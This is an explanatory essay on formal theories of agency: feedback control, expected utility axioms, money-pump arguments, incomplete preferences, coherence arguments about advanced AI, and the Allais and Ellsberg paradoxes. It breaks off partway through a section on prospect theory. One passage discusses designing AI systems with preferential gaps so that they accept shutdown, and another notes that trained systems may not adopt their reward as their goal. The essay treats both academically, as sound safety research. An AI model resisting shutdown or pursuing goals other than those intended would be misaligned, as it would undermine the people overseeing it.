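# The search for a unified formal theory of agency and its track record

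## What would a formal theory of agency have to do?

In economics, biology, philosophy and computer science, an agent is a system that people describe as choosing actions based on its beliefs to pursue its goals. A person buying a house is a clear example. Researchers also use the word for firms, animals, single cells, chess programs and, more controversially, thermostats. A formal theory of agency replaces everyday words such as "belief" and "goal" with mathematical objects, so that researchers can prove things about agents in general or predict what a particular agent will do.

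Several research traditions have tried to build such a theory. Expected utility theory describes an agent as ranking its options by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an ideal learner that plans by averaging over every environment a computer could simulate. The free energy principle, proposed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes systems that stay distinct from their surroundings as if they were predicting those surroundings. Agent foundations, a smaller line of work begun largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concerns what agents are and how ideal ones would reason, including agents that are part of the world they reason about. None of these has become the accepted theory, and researchers still disagree about whether agency is too complicated for one or there is another reason.

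### Origins

Purpose had a poor reputation in science before the Second World War, because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a short paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), did much to rehabilitate it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. The paper called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition. It reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, where the remaining distance from the goal controls what the system does next. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock doesn't, because it moves towards no final condition even though somebody designed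 it for a purpose. A cat chasing a mouse also predicts, which the torpedo need not do, since the cat runs to where the mouse is going to be.

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave economists a different approach that began with preferences. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the average of some numerical utility.

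Different fields have since developed their own accounts of agency. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, shows how much they differ using the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with no nervous system that finds the shortest route between food sources in a maze. A control theorist models each tube of the mould as correcting a local error, and expects no learning from one trial to the next. A developmental biologist treats regions of the cell as sub-agents with local goals, and expects the mould to adapt to disturbances it has never met. A computer scientist treats the mould as a distributed search whose running time can be bounded. Many cognitive scientists would not call it an agent, because it has no working memory and no representation of a goal. Hallgren thinks that each model is a compression suited to particular predictions, and that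 no field has found the true one.

### A common setting

*Math for AI Safety* (2026), by the mathematician Lionel Levine, provides a compact shared vocabulary for comparing these accounts. At each time step, the world is in some hidden state *z*. The agent receives an observation *x*, which is a noisy and incomplete function of *z*, and takes an action *a*. The world then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and chance. The history *h* is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history.

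The definitions so far don't involve beliefs or goals, so even a vending machine has a policy. The world-model represents beliefs. It is a pair (*p*, *T*), where *p*(*x* | *z*) is the probability of each observation in each state, and *T*(*z*′ | *z*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* turns state *z* into state *z*′. The model can be wrong about the real world. In Levine's example, a delivery drone has a map that marks a motorway as the customer's address, so it leaves the pizza in traffic even though nothing is wrong with its goal.

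The agent's belief *q* is a probability distribution over the hidden states. At every step, the agent uses *T* to predict how likely each state is after its last action, then corrects that forecast using the new observation. Suppose the forecast gives even odds that a room is cold or warm, and the sensor reads "cold" 90% of the time in a cold room and 20% of the time in a warm one. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a cold room after a "cold" reading is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%.

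A utility function *u* represents the goal by assigning a number to every possible course of events. An expected-utility maximiser picks the policy with the highest average *u* over the futures its world-model predicts.

### One thermostat, three descriptions

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C in a room that warms by half a degree per step when the heating is on and cools by half a degree per step when it is off. An engineer can describe the thermostat with a rule that turns the heating on when the reading is below 20°C and off otherwise. This is negative feedback in the 1943 sense, and the rule makes no reference to beliefs.

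We can also give the device a world-model that contains those two half-degree changes, and a utility of −(*x* − 20)², which makes being two degrees out four times as bad as being one degree out. At 18°C, heating leads to 18.5 and a utility of −2.25, while staying off leads to 17.5 and −6.25. At 21°C, staying off has the higher utility. Across all temperatures, the best action for the next step is to heat exactly when the reading is below 20, as the engineer's rule prescribes, so the thermostat is a utility maximiser.

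The remaining description replaces the utility with a *goal distribution* *g*, a bell curve over temperatures centred on 20. This is treated as the thermostat's forecast that the room will be at about 20°C. The surprise of a reading *x* is defined as −log *g*(*x*), so less probable readings are more surprising. For a bell curve, surprise grows with the square of the distance from 20, and the action that minimises expected surprise is again the engineer's. Levine sums up this way of writing goals as "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true." Active inference, the theory of action built on the free energy principle, starts with this kind of goal and adds a bonus for actions that bring information. The bonus doesn't change the thermostat's choice, since both actions leave it equally certain of the next reading.

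Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, gave an active inference account of a real device of this sort, the Watt governor, which mechanically regulates the speed of a steam engine. Utility readings are just as easy to find. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that every linear system whose control depends only on its present state is optimal for some quadratic measure of performance. An on-off thermostat isn't linear, but the arithmetic above gives it a utility reading too.

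A thermostat can be described as if it had a utility function or a forecast. Such as-if descriptions fit its behaviour but leave open whether anything inside the device computes either one. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) makes this point about the governor, arguing that, to an outside observer, it is better thought of as *being* a model of its surroundings than as *having* one.

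An as-if description can also be made to fit behaviour that should count against it. Levine imagines wiring the thermostat's output to an air conditioner. As the room cools, the thermostat calls for more heat, and the air conditioner cools the room further. The engineer's rule predicts this, but the utility description does so only if one adds that the thermostat believes it is heating the room and keeps believing this despite mounting evidence. A utility maximiser that was unsure of *T* and learned about it from the readings would soon have reversed its policy.

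Theorists disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) trace the disagreement through the literature in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. Some standard accounts in artificial intelligence count simple feedback devices as agents, while philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas insisted that thermostats only behave like agents in some ways. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a thermostat is not an agent because it does nothing with its setpoint except compare the temperature against it. McGregor and colleagues stay neutral. They argue that even if the sceptics are right, it is worth having a theory of the sense in which a thermostat acts as though it were an agent.

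### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the as-if idea its best-known form. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the term for systems whose behaviour one can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. *True Believers* (1981) compared this method of prediction with two others. In the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it works as its makers intended, which is how one can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, that assumption fails and one has to return to the physical stance. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and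 predicts that it will act accordingly.

Dennett saw the objection that even the lectern in his lecture room could be said to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to remain there, which would explain why it stays put. He replied that this gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs to match. McGregor and colleagues have since proved that for any deterministic behaviour, there is some combination of environment and goal for which that behaviour is the uniquely best policy. We need only credit the system with believing that any departure from what it actually does would permanently ruin its chances. The researchers doubt that such interpretations are often useful, but their framework cannot yet distinguish the better ones from the rest.

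Almost any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of some goal, so an intentional description needs a further justification. One is that it explains the behaviour more simply than a mechanical description does. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, contrast three cases. Newton's laws explain a falling stone's parabolic path better than saying that the stone wants to reach the ground, which leaves the path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near 20". A mechanical description of the network that picks moves in the go program AlphaGo is a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at go" covers most of what one needs to know. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds that an intentional description should unify behaviours that have no single mechanical explanation.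 An animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different cues, and wanting food explains all of these behaviours, although no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because a single switch explains everything it does.

Dennett denied that this makes agency subjective, or that agency would vanish for a sufficiently clever observer. He imagined Martians who can calculate the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares. If they fail to see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. On his view, we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it then works is an objective matter.

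### Three kinds of claim

Dennett predicts what an agent *will* do from what a rational agent *ought* to do. He also holds that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer. Each of these two steps needs its own evidence, but they are easy to miss because the mathematics is the same throughout.

Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps she has the drink she started with and is three pence poorer. One possible claim is that she ought not to choose like this. That depends on whether she could have avoided the loss and has reason to mind it, so showing that most people choose as she does would not refute it. A second claim is that people do not in fact choose like this, which experiments can settle. A third is that nothing counts as an agent unless its preferences are more consistent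 than hers. This is a proposal about how to classify things, and its merit depends on whether the things it groups together have much else in common.

An argument of one kind supports a claim of another kind only with an extra premise. For instance, "cyclical preferences lose money" supports "successful agents will not have them" only if we add something like Levine's suggestion that competition eliminates agents that others can exploit. This might well be true in a currency market, but it is much less clear for somebody choosing a drink.

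### Frameworks and process theories

Even a claim about how agents actually behave may not be testable as it stands. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, uses an example from ecology to explain why. In 1910 Alfred Lotka published equations for the concentrations of chemicals in a self-catalysing reaction. In the 1920s Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had increased and their prey had declined while the First World War kept fishing boats in port. Fish counts could have refuted Volterra's explanation but not the equations themselves, which describe fish only when someone interprets the variables as fish populations. Andrews holds that the free energy principle is a mathematical structure of the same sort, and that demanding that it be falsifiable is a category mistake.

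Proponents of the principle largely agree. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls it almost tautological and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to simulate a ball's path but doesn't explain how to throw the ball. An experiment can refute only a process theory, which is a specific account of the mechanism by which a system does what the principle describes.

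Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, shows how many assumptions are needed to derive predictive coding from the free energy principle. Predictive coding is the hypothesis that feedback pathways in the brain carry predictions while feedforward pathways carry the errors. To derive it, Friston and his colleagues had to assume that the brain's model is a hierarchy, that its beliefs take the form of independent bell curves, that a quadratic approximation to the free energy is accurate enough, and that the brain improves its beliefs by moving step by step down the slope of that approximation. If brain recordings contradicted predictive coding, any one of these assumptions might be wrong, so the recordings would not refute the principle.

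Expected utility theory has the same structure. The claim that a person maximises expected utility rules out almost no single choice until someone specifies what she values and believes. If an economist adds that she cares only about her final wealth and knows the true odds, her choices among a few well-chosen bets can prove him wrong.

A framework can be respectable even if data cannot refute it, as probability theory is. The problem arises when people credit a framework for the process theories that succeed but don't blame it for those that fail. Gershman's remedy is to ask which assumption each result depends on. A framework can also fail because it has nothing to apply to. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) notes that if most physical systems had fallen outside the class that the principle of least action covers, the principle would have been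 "effectively falsified" and its mathematics would have been only a curiosity.

### Standards for judging the record

A fair test of a theory of agency must therefore cover more than the correctness of its proofs, but it should not require mathematics alone to make predictions. Four standards seem reasonable.

The theory's assumptions should hold, at least roughly, for real systems. Exact Bayesian updating, for example, requires summing over every possible hidden state, which no physical agent can do when there are many states. A theorem about agents that update exactly may still be informative about agents that don't, but someone has to show how the result carries over.

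The theory, together with whatever its users add to it, should rule something out. The story about the lectern doesn't meet this requirement, because if the lectern had toppled over, we could have said that it was tired of being at the centre of the civilised world.

It should also predict better than some alternative, which may be a simple rule. Describing the thermostat as a utility maximiser correctly predicts when the heating will come on, but the engineer's one-line rule does too, and it is simpler.

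Finally, the theory should have helped someone build or measure something. A framework can do this without predicting anything itself. Andrews gives the example of the physicist Edwin Jaynes's maximum entropy principle, a method for choosing probability distributions that scientists use in many fields.

The feedback theory of 1943 meets these standards well within its narrow scope. A target-seeking torpedo is built to satisfy the theory's central assumption, and the theory's definition of purpose excludes clocks. The theory also implies that a machine which corrects its errors too strongly will overshoot its target in wider and wider oscillations. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that patients with damage to the cerebellum do this when they lift a glass of water to their lips, and suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control such feedback. But in all these cases the goal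 is given in advance. Feedback alone does not explain how an agent comes to have one goal rather than another, or what it should do when its goals conflict.

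## Must a rational agent maximise expected utility?

Expected utility theory deals with conflicting goals by putting everything an agent cares about on one numerical scale. Its defenders rely on representation theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which derive that scale from axioms about preferences, and on arguments that an agent who breaks the axioms will end up worse off.

### From preferences to utilities

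The theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved is about lotteries. A lottery gives each of a finite list of outcomes a probability, and a sure thing is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. There are four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries *L* and *M*, the agent likes *L* at least as much as *M*, or *M* at least as much as *L*, or both (in which case she is indifferent).
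- *Transitivity*: if she likes *L* at least as much as *M*, and *M* at least as much as *N*, then she likes *L* at least as much as *N*.
- *Independence*: if she prefers *L* to *M*, then she also prefers a chance *p* of *L* to the same chance of *M*, provided that both gambles give her the same third lottery *N* the rest of the time.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers *L* to *M* and *M* to *N*, then some gamble between *L* and *N* is better than *M* in her eyes, and some other gamble between them is worse.

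Preferences obey all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function *u* such that the agent likes *L* at least as much as *M* if and only if

Σ *L*(ω)*u*(ω) ≥ Σ *M*(ω)*u*(ω),

where *L*(ω) is the probability of outcome ω in lottery *L*, and the sums run over all outcomes. As Levine notes, the function is unique up to replacing *u* by *au* + *b* with *a* > 0. Its zero and its unit are therefore as arbitrary as those of a temperature scale.

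An agent's utilities can be derived from her preferences between gambles. Suppose a woman prefers a week in Rome to a week in Brighton, and a week in Brighton to a week at home. We assign Rome a utility of 1 and home 0, then offer her a choice between Brighton for sure and a gamble that sends her to Rome with probability *p* and otherwise leaves her at home. She takes the gamble when *p* is close to 1 and refuses it when *p* is close to 0, and the axioms guarantee a single value in between at which she is indifferent. If that value is 0.6, the utility of Brighton is 0.6.

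Independence then lets us replace Brighton with its equivalent gamble wherever it appears. A coin toss between Brighton and home becomes a 30% chance of Rome (0.5 × 0.6), so she should prefer a 35% chance of Rome to the coin toss. Any lottery over the three outcomes can be converted to a chance of Rome in the same way, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. The conversion treats a gamble whose prize is another gamble as equal to a single gamble with the same final odds. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this assumption as a separate axiom, called Reduction.

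The 0.6 describes which gambles she would accept. It doesn't mean that she would enjoy Brighton 60% as much as Rome, because somebody who enjoyed both places exactly as she does but disliked risk more would give Brighton a higher number.

### Probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, which is reasonable in a casino but not when deciding whether to start a business. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that doesn't require given probabilities. He began with preferences among acts, where an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If a woman would rather win £100 on rain tomorrow than win £100 on a fair coin landing heads, she treats rain as more likely than not. By comparing rain with finer and finer gambles, such as particular runs of coin tosses, we can narrow its probability down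 to a single number. Savage showed that preferences obeying his axioms fix both a probability function and a utility function, and that the agent ranks acts by the resulting expected utility.

One of these axioms is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same result whenever some event happens, that result should not affect the choice between them. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices in which many people violate this principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a $100 bet on red to one on black, but prefer a $100 bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse, so no assignment of probabilities fits both. Within each choice, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so by Savage's principle that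 payoff should not affect which bet people prefer.

Neither theorem shows that people who violate the axiom because they dislike unknown odds are making a mistake. They may reply that the axiom is wrong. Answering them requires an independent reason to obey the axioms, and the usual one is that anyone who doesn't will make plainly bad choices when facing a sequence of decisions.

### Money pumps

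Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 whose dean has three contracts to offer. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic goes by prestige when the salaries are close and by money when they are far apart, so she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges $20 for each swap, but $1 would have the same effect. Suppose she starts with contract A and $100.

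| Swap | Contract she now holds | Cash she has left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | $100 |
| A for C | C | $99 |
| C for B | B | $98 |
| B for A | A | $97 |

After 33 rounds she has the full professorship and one dollar.

This works only if she doesn't foresee the later offers. Suppose she knows the dean will make these three offers and then stop. She can tell that she would accept the last one, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $97. She would rather keep C and $99, so she makes the first swap, refuses the second, and ends up with a contract she prefers to the one she started with.

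Gustafsson describes another scheme that gets money from her even if she knows all of it in advance. The dean first asks for a dollar to go away and leave her with A. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that, to swap A for C at no charge. She knows that she would accept C at the end. Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, which she likes less, so she would accept B. Refusing to pay the dollar would then leave her with B, and she prefers A to B by more than a dollar. She therefore pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

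Older money pumps against agents with foresight relied on the assumption that the victim would keep trusting her own rationality even after acting irrationally. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* tries to fix this weakness. In the dean's second scheme, every choice the victim would make by reasoning backwards ends the bargaining, so the argument doesn't need the assumption.

She might still escape by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to refuse C at the last step, even though she prefers it to what she has and has nothing further to gain by refusing.

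Pumps of this sort work against cyclic preferences, but Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that preferences can violate transitivity without being cyclic. Somebody who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar in her coffee may be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, yet prefer three to one. Gustafsson addresses this case with gambles in which a three-way draw decides how many lumps she gets. Depending on the draw, the first gamble gives her 1, 2 or 3 lumps, the second 2, 3 or 1, and the third 3, 1 or 2. The first gamble is as good as the second in two of the cases and better in the other, and the same is true of the second compared with the third and the third compared with the first. If she prefers a gamble that is never worse and sometimes better, her preferences among the three gambles form a cycle.

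### The other axioms

There is also a money pump for independence. Suppose a man prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, because he doesn't want to risk getting nothing. He also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since he might get nothing either way. These preferences violate independence, because each gamble in the second pair is a two-in-three chance of the corresponding option in the first.

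Now suppose his one-in-three gamble has two stages. He has a two-in-three chance of reaching the even bet for $3 million, and if he reaches it, somebody will offer him $1 million in its place. He knows he would accept. The offer therefore turns his gamble into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which he likes less. So he pays a small fee at the start to prevent the offer, even though he could refuse it later.

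Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, extend this kind of argument to people who dislike unknown odds. Suppose a woman would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on drawing a red ball from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion, and would also rather bet on tails than on black. She will soon learn whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, heads and red win together, as do tails and black, so she will be indifferent within each pair. If they don't match, heads wins exactly when black does, and tails exactly when red does. If in that case she would be happy to hold red rather than heads, her present preference for heads over red will vanish or reverse whatever she learns. If she would still prefer heads to red, she must also prefer black to tails, so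 her present preference for tails over black will vanish or reverse instead. Elga and Gustafsson prove that an agent who can foresee such a change will give up, for no gain, something she could have kept.

Continuity still lacks a full money-pump argument. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept any risk of sudden death, however small, for the second bar. She will pay the same fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death as to remove a 1% risk. An exploiter can bring the probability of getting her money for nothing as close to 1 as he likes, but he can't make it certain. Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument".

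### The completeness objection

People who make forecasts about AI often rely on a coherence argument, an argument that an agent will accept avoidable losses unless it maximises expected utility. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked why an artificial intelligence should care which formalism is popular in academia. He and others have argued that any agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They conclude that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility, because such systems will not follow dominated strategies.

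No theorem establishes the claim about dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage contain nothing about losses. Dutch book theorems show that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. An agent that names a price for every swap can provably be money-pumped if its preferences are cyclic, but an agent that can name all those prices already has complete preferences.

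Having to choose doesn't guarantee that an agent's preferences are complete, because she can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Suppose a graduate can't decide between a job as a lawyer and a job as a musician. If she were indifferent, an extra dollar on the lawyer's salary would make her prefer that job. If it doesn't, she has a *preferential gap*, and no single utility function can represent her preferences. The question here is whether the gap must make her worse off, which is separate from whether some values really are incomparable.

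She can certainly lose money. If she swaps the lawyer's post for the musician's, and then swaps that for the lawyer's post at a dollar less, she ends up a dollar worse off, even though neither swap goes against her preferences. She could avoid this by accepting a swap only if she prefers the new option to what she has. But she would then also miss the chance to go from the lawyer's post to the musician's and then to the lawyer's post at a dollar more.

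A better rule is never to choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She has given up the lawyer's post at full pay, so she won't take it at a dollar less, and she keeps the musician's post. If she knows what offers are coming and her strict preferences are transitive, the rule will never make her choose against a preference. It could do so only if every remaining option were worse than one she had turned down, but she would have foreseen this and not turned that option down.

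The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building AI systems with preferential gaps so that they will let people shut them down. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that such systems would follow dominated strategies. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) answers the objection by proving that an agent with such gaps can avoid accepting sure losses or missing sure gains, even when chance affects what happens next, if it follows a certain rule. At each step, the agent considers the plans still open to it, sets aside any it likes less than another, and never picks one that an earlier available plan dominated. A set of utility functions can represent the agent's preferences, where it prefers one option to another only when all the functions agree.

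### What the defenders of completeness reply

Gustafsson thinks that past options shouldn't affect a present choice. When the graduate chooses between the musician's post and the lawyer's post at a dollar less, the original lawyer's post is no longer available, and its loss is a sunk cost. Taking the lower salary at that point therefore can't be irrational. Since making both swaps is irrational, the first swap must have been the mistake. He concludes that someone with gaps in her preferences must avoid any choice that might leave her worse off and can't leave her better off.

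He then describes a case in which this caution leads her to pay for a post she already has. She holds the lawyer's post and will get up to four offers, each made only if she refuses the one before. The offers are, in order, to pay $1 to keep the post and end the bargaining, to pay $2 for the same thing, to swap to the musician's post, and to swap to the musician's post at a salary $1 lower. She might accept the fourth offer, so to avoid the lower salary she would accept the third. At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between the musician's post and the lawyer's post minus $2. She can't rank these, so she might pay the $2. To avoid that risk, she pays $1 at the start.

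The rule about past options would protect her here too. Once she has refused the musician's post at full pay, she won't accept it at a dollar less, so she can refuse all four offers and keep what she had. The disagreement is about whether a rational agent may follow the rule. Gustafsson's claim is about what rationality requires, and he says that his argument against cyclic preferences is not meant to show that acyclic ones are useful. A forecast about AI needs evidence that AI systems won't in fact follow such a rule, but it seems easy to build a system that remembers what it has turned down.

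Another reply is that the rule works only by filling in the gaps in the graduate's preferences. Once she has moved to the musician's post, she refuses the lower lawyer's salary, just as she would if she had ranked the musician's post higher all along. After enough choices, she might be indistinguishable from somebody with complete preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* compares her to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still had no preference for hay. There is also a proof that, in cases without chance events, some sets of options will always stay unranked for agents that meet options they had never thought of.

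Critics of this answer say that an agent that chooses a whole plan at the outset is merely completing its preferences then. If its offers depend on chance, an agent that wants to waste nothing must decide beforehand how much it would give up in one case to gain in another. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to often *look* as though they have a single utility function. But if an agent picks its plan arbitrarily, nobody can work out that function before it chooses.

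### Will advanced systems avoid exploitation?

The coherence argument also works only if AI systems avoid dominated strategies. Levine's suggestion that competition eliminates exploitable agents gives some reason to expect this, and developers will presumably discard systems that waste money. But companies face fierce competition too, and many of their boards decide by majority vote. If one director ranks three projects X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Such boards survive, perhaps because hardly anyone can money-pump them. That would require knowing the board's preferences, controlling the things it wants, and being able to keep making offers.

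Consistent preferences also do little to protect an agent from most kinds of exploitation, such as fraudsters who lie or better-informed traders who profit from what the agent doesn't know. A developer with limited resources might do more for an AI system by improving its knowledge of the stock market than by removing its last inconsistency. Complete consistency may also be infeasible, since calculating expected utilities exactly is intractable when there are many possible states of the world.

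A system that improves its own successors might not want to remove its cyclic preferences either. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it could remove the cycle by building a successor that prefers A to C. But that successor would give up resources to get A instead of C, an outcome the original system considers worse.

Pressure to perform well probably makes AI systems more consistent in situations where inconsistency is frequent and does serious harm to their performance. Cyclic preferences, for example, would do more harm to a system that trades with strangers all day than to one that sorts photographs. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that all advanced systems will maximise expected utility, but researchers can test it by measuring how consistent a system's choices are.

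### The emptiness problem

Even if every advanced system maximised expected utility, we could not predict from that alone what any of them would do. Any policy that always gives a definite action maximises expected utility for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every complete history in which the agent acts as the policy prescribes, and 0 to all others, so the policy has an expected utility of 1, the maximum. McGregor and colleagues reached a similar result by attributing odd beliefs to a system, but this construction works even if the system's beliefs are perfectly accurate.

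The academic who paid the dean three times is no exception. She may value holding contract A after three bribes more than holding it after none. If so, she never returned to where she began, and she lost nothing she cared about. A money pump therefore works only if we have already decided that some differences between outcomes don't count.

Gustafsson proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Suppose a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home when staying would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle unless we count a cowardly evening at home as a different outcome from an ordinary one. The proposal lets us do so, because it is reasonable to care about cowardice. Gustafsson thinks it is not reasonable to care, for its own sake, about whether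 one has been money-pumped. He acknowledges that his proposal is "a departure from a purely formal approach". It also doesn't help much with forecasting, because an AI system might care about something that no rational person would.

Defenders of coherence arguments reply that only some utility functions are worth considering. The one constructed above is just a copy of the policy, so it predicts nothing new. By contrast, a chess program's utility function can be as short as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and it helps predict the program's moves in new positions. Defenders also argue that resources such as money, energy and time are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that wastes them will usually do worse by its own standards. And even for complete histories, the theory wouldn't be empty if we could observe how a system chooses between *gambles* over them, because those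 choices might violate independence.

This answer is convincing for chess, where we know what winning is, but less so for an investment system that refuses to trade on inside information. The refusals are a waste if the system's utility may depend only on money, but not if it may also depend on how the system makes the money. We can't choose between these descriptions by preferring simple utility functions, because "make a profit without insider trading" is nearly as short as "make a profit". We need to know something about how the system came to have its goals. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by scoring its actions with a numerical reward. Levine warns that the trained system often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, especially in conditions that differ from its training, so we can't simply take the reward to be its utility function.

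## How much of human choice have compact theories predicted?

Economists have long used expected utility theory to describe how people choose, as well as how they should. Experimenters usually avoid the emptiness problem by telling participants the odds and assuming that they care only about the money they might win.

### The Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais asked how people would choose between A and B, and between C and D:

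| Gamble | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer A to B because they don't want to risk losing a guaranteed $1 million. They also prefer D to C because a 10% chance and an 11% chance seem much the same, and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million.

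No utility function fits both preferences. Let *u*₀, *u*₁ and *u*₅ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B means that

*u*₁ > 0.10*u*₅ + 0.89*u*₁ + 0.01*u*₀,

and subtracting 0.89*u*₁ from both sides gives

0.11*u*₁ > 0.10*u*₅ + 0.01*u*₀.

Preferring D to C means that

0.10*u*₅ + 0.90*u*₀ > 0.11*u*₁ + 0.89*u*₀,

and subtracting 0.89*u*₀ gives

0.10*u*₅ + 0.01*u*₀ > 0.11*u*₁,

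which contradicts the earlier result. The choices violate the independence axiom, because C and D are just A and B with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing. We could rescue the theory by counting "nothing, after turning down a sure million" as a worse outcome than ordinary nothing, but then it would predict much less.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites a 1974 study in which 17 of 29 people showed Allais's pattern. The pattern is well known, but it depends on how the experiment is designed. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) examined 81 experiments and found that the pattern tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters list each prize with its overall probability rather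 than describing a gamble in stages. The last finding is hard to explain with any theory that takes only the final odds as its input, since the odds are the same either way. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2025) found that the other well-known violation of independence, the one behind the money pump with the $3 million gamble, similarly depends on design.

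Many people offered bets on Ellsberg's urn choose whichever one has known odds, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. No set of probabilities would lead someone to make these choices by averaging over them as the theory requires. This differs from Allais's gambles, where people are told the probabilities but fail to average over them in that way.

### Prospect theory

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, which changes both the utilities and the probabilities in the expected utility formula.

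A *value function* replaces utility. It measures gains and losses from a reference point, such as what the person has now, rather than total wealth. It flattens in both directions, so the difference between winning $100 and $200 matters more than the difference between winning $1,100 and $1,200. This tends to make people cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid a loss, which Kahneman and Tversky called the reflection effect. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, so losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases.

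A *weighting function* *w* replaces each probability with a decision weight. One common form is

*w*(*p*) = δ*p*^γ / (δ*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ),

where δ and γ are numbers that researchers estimate from people's choices. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, obtained δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525 for a group of Swiss students. With these values, dropping from certainty to a 99% chance reduces the weight by about 0.15, while dropping from 11% to 10% reduces it by less than 0.01.

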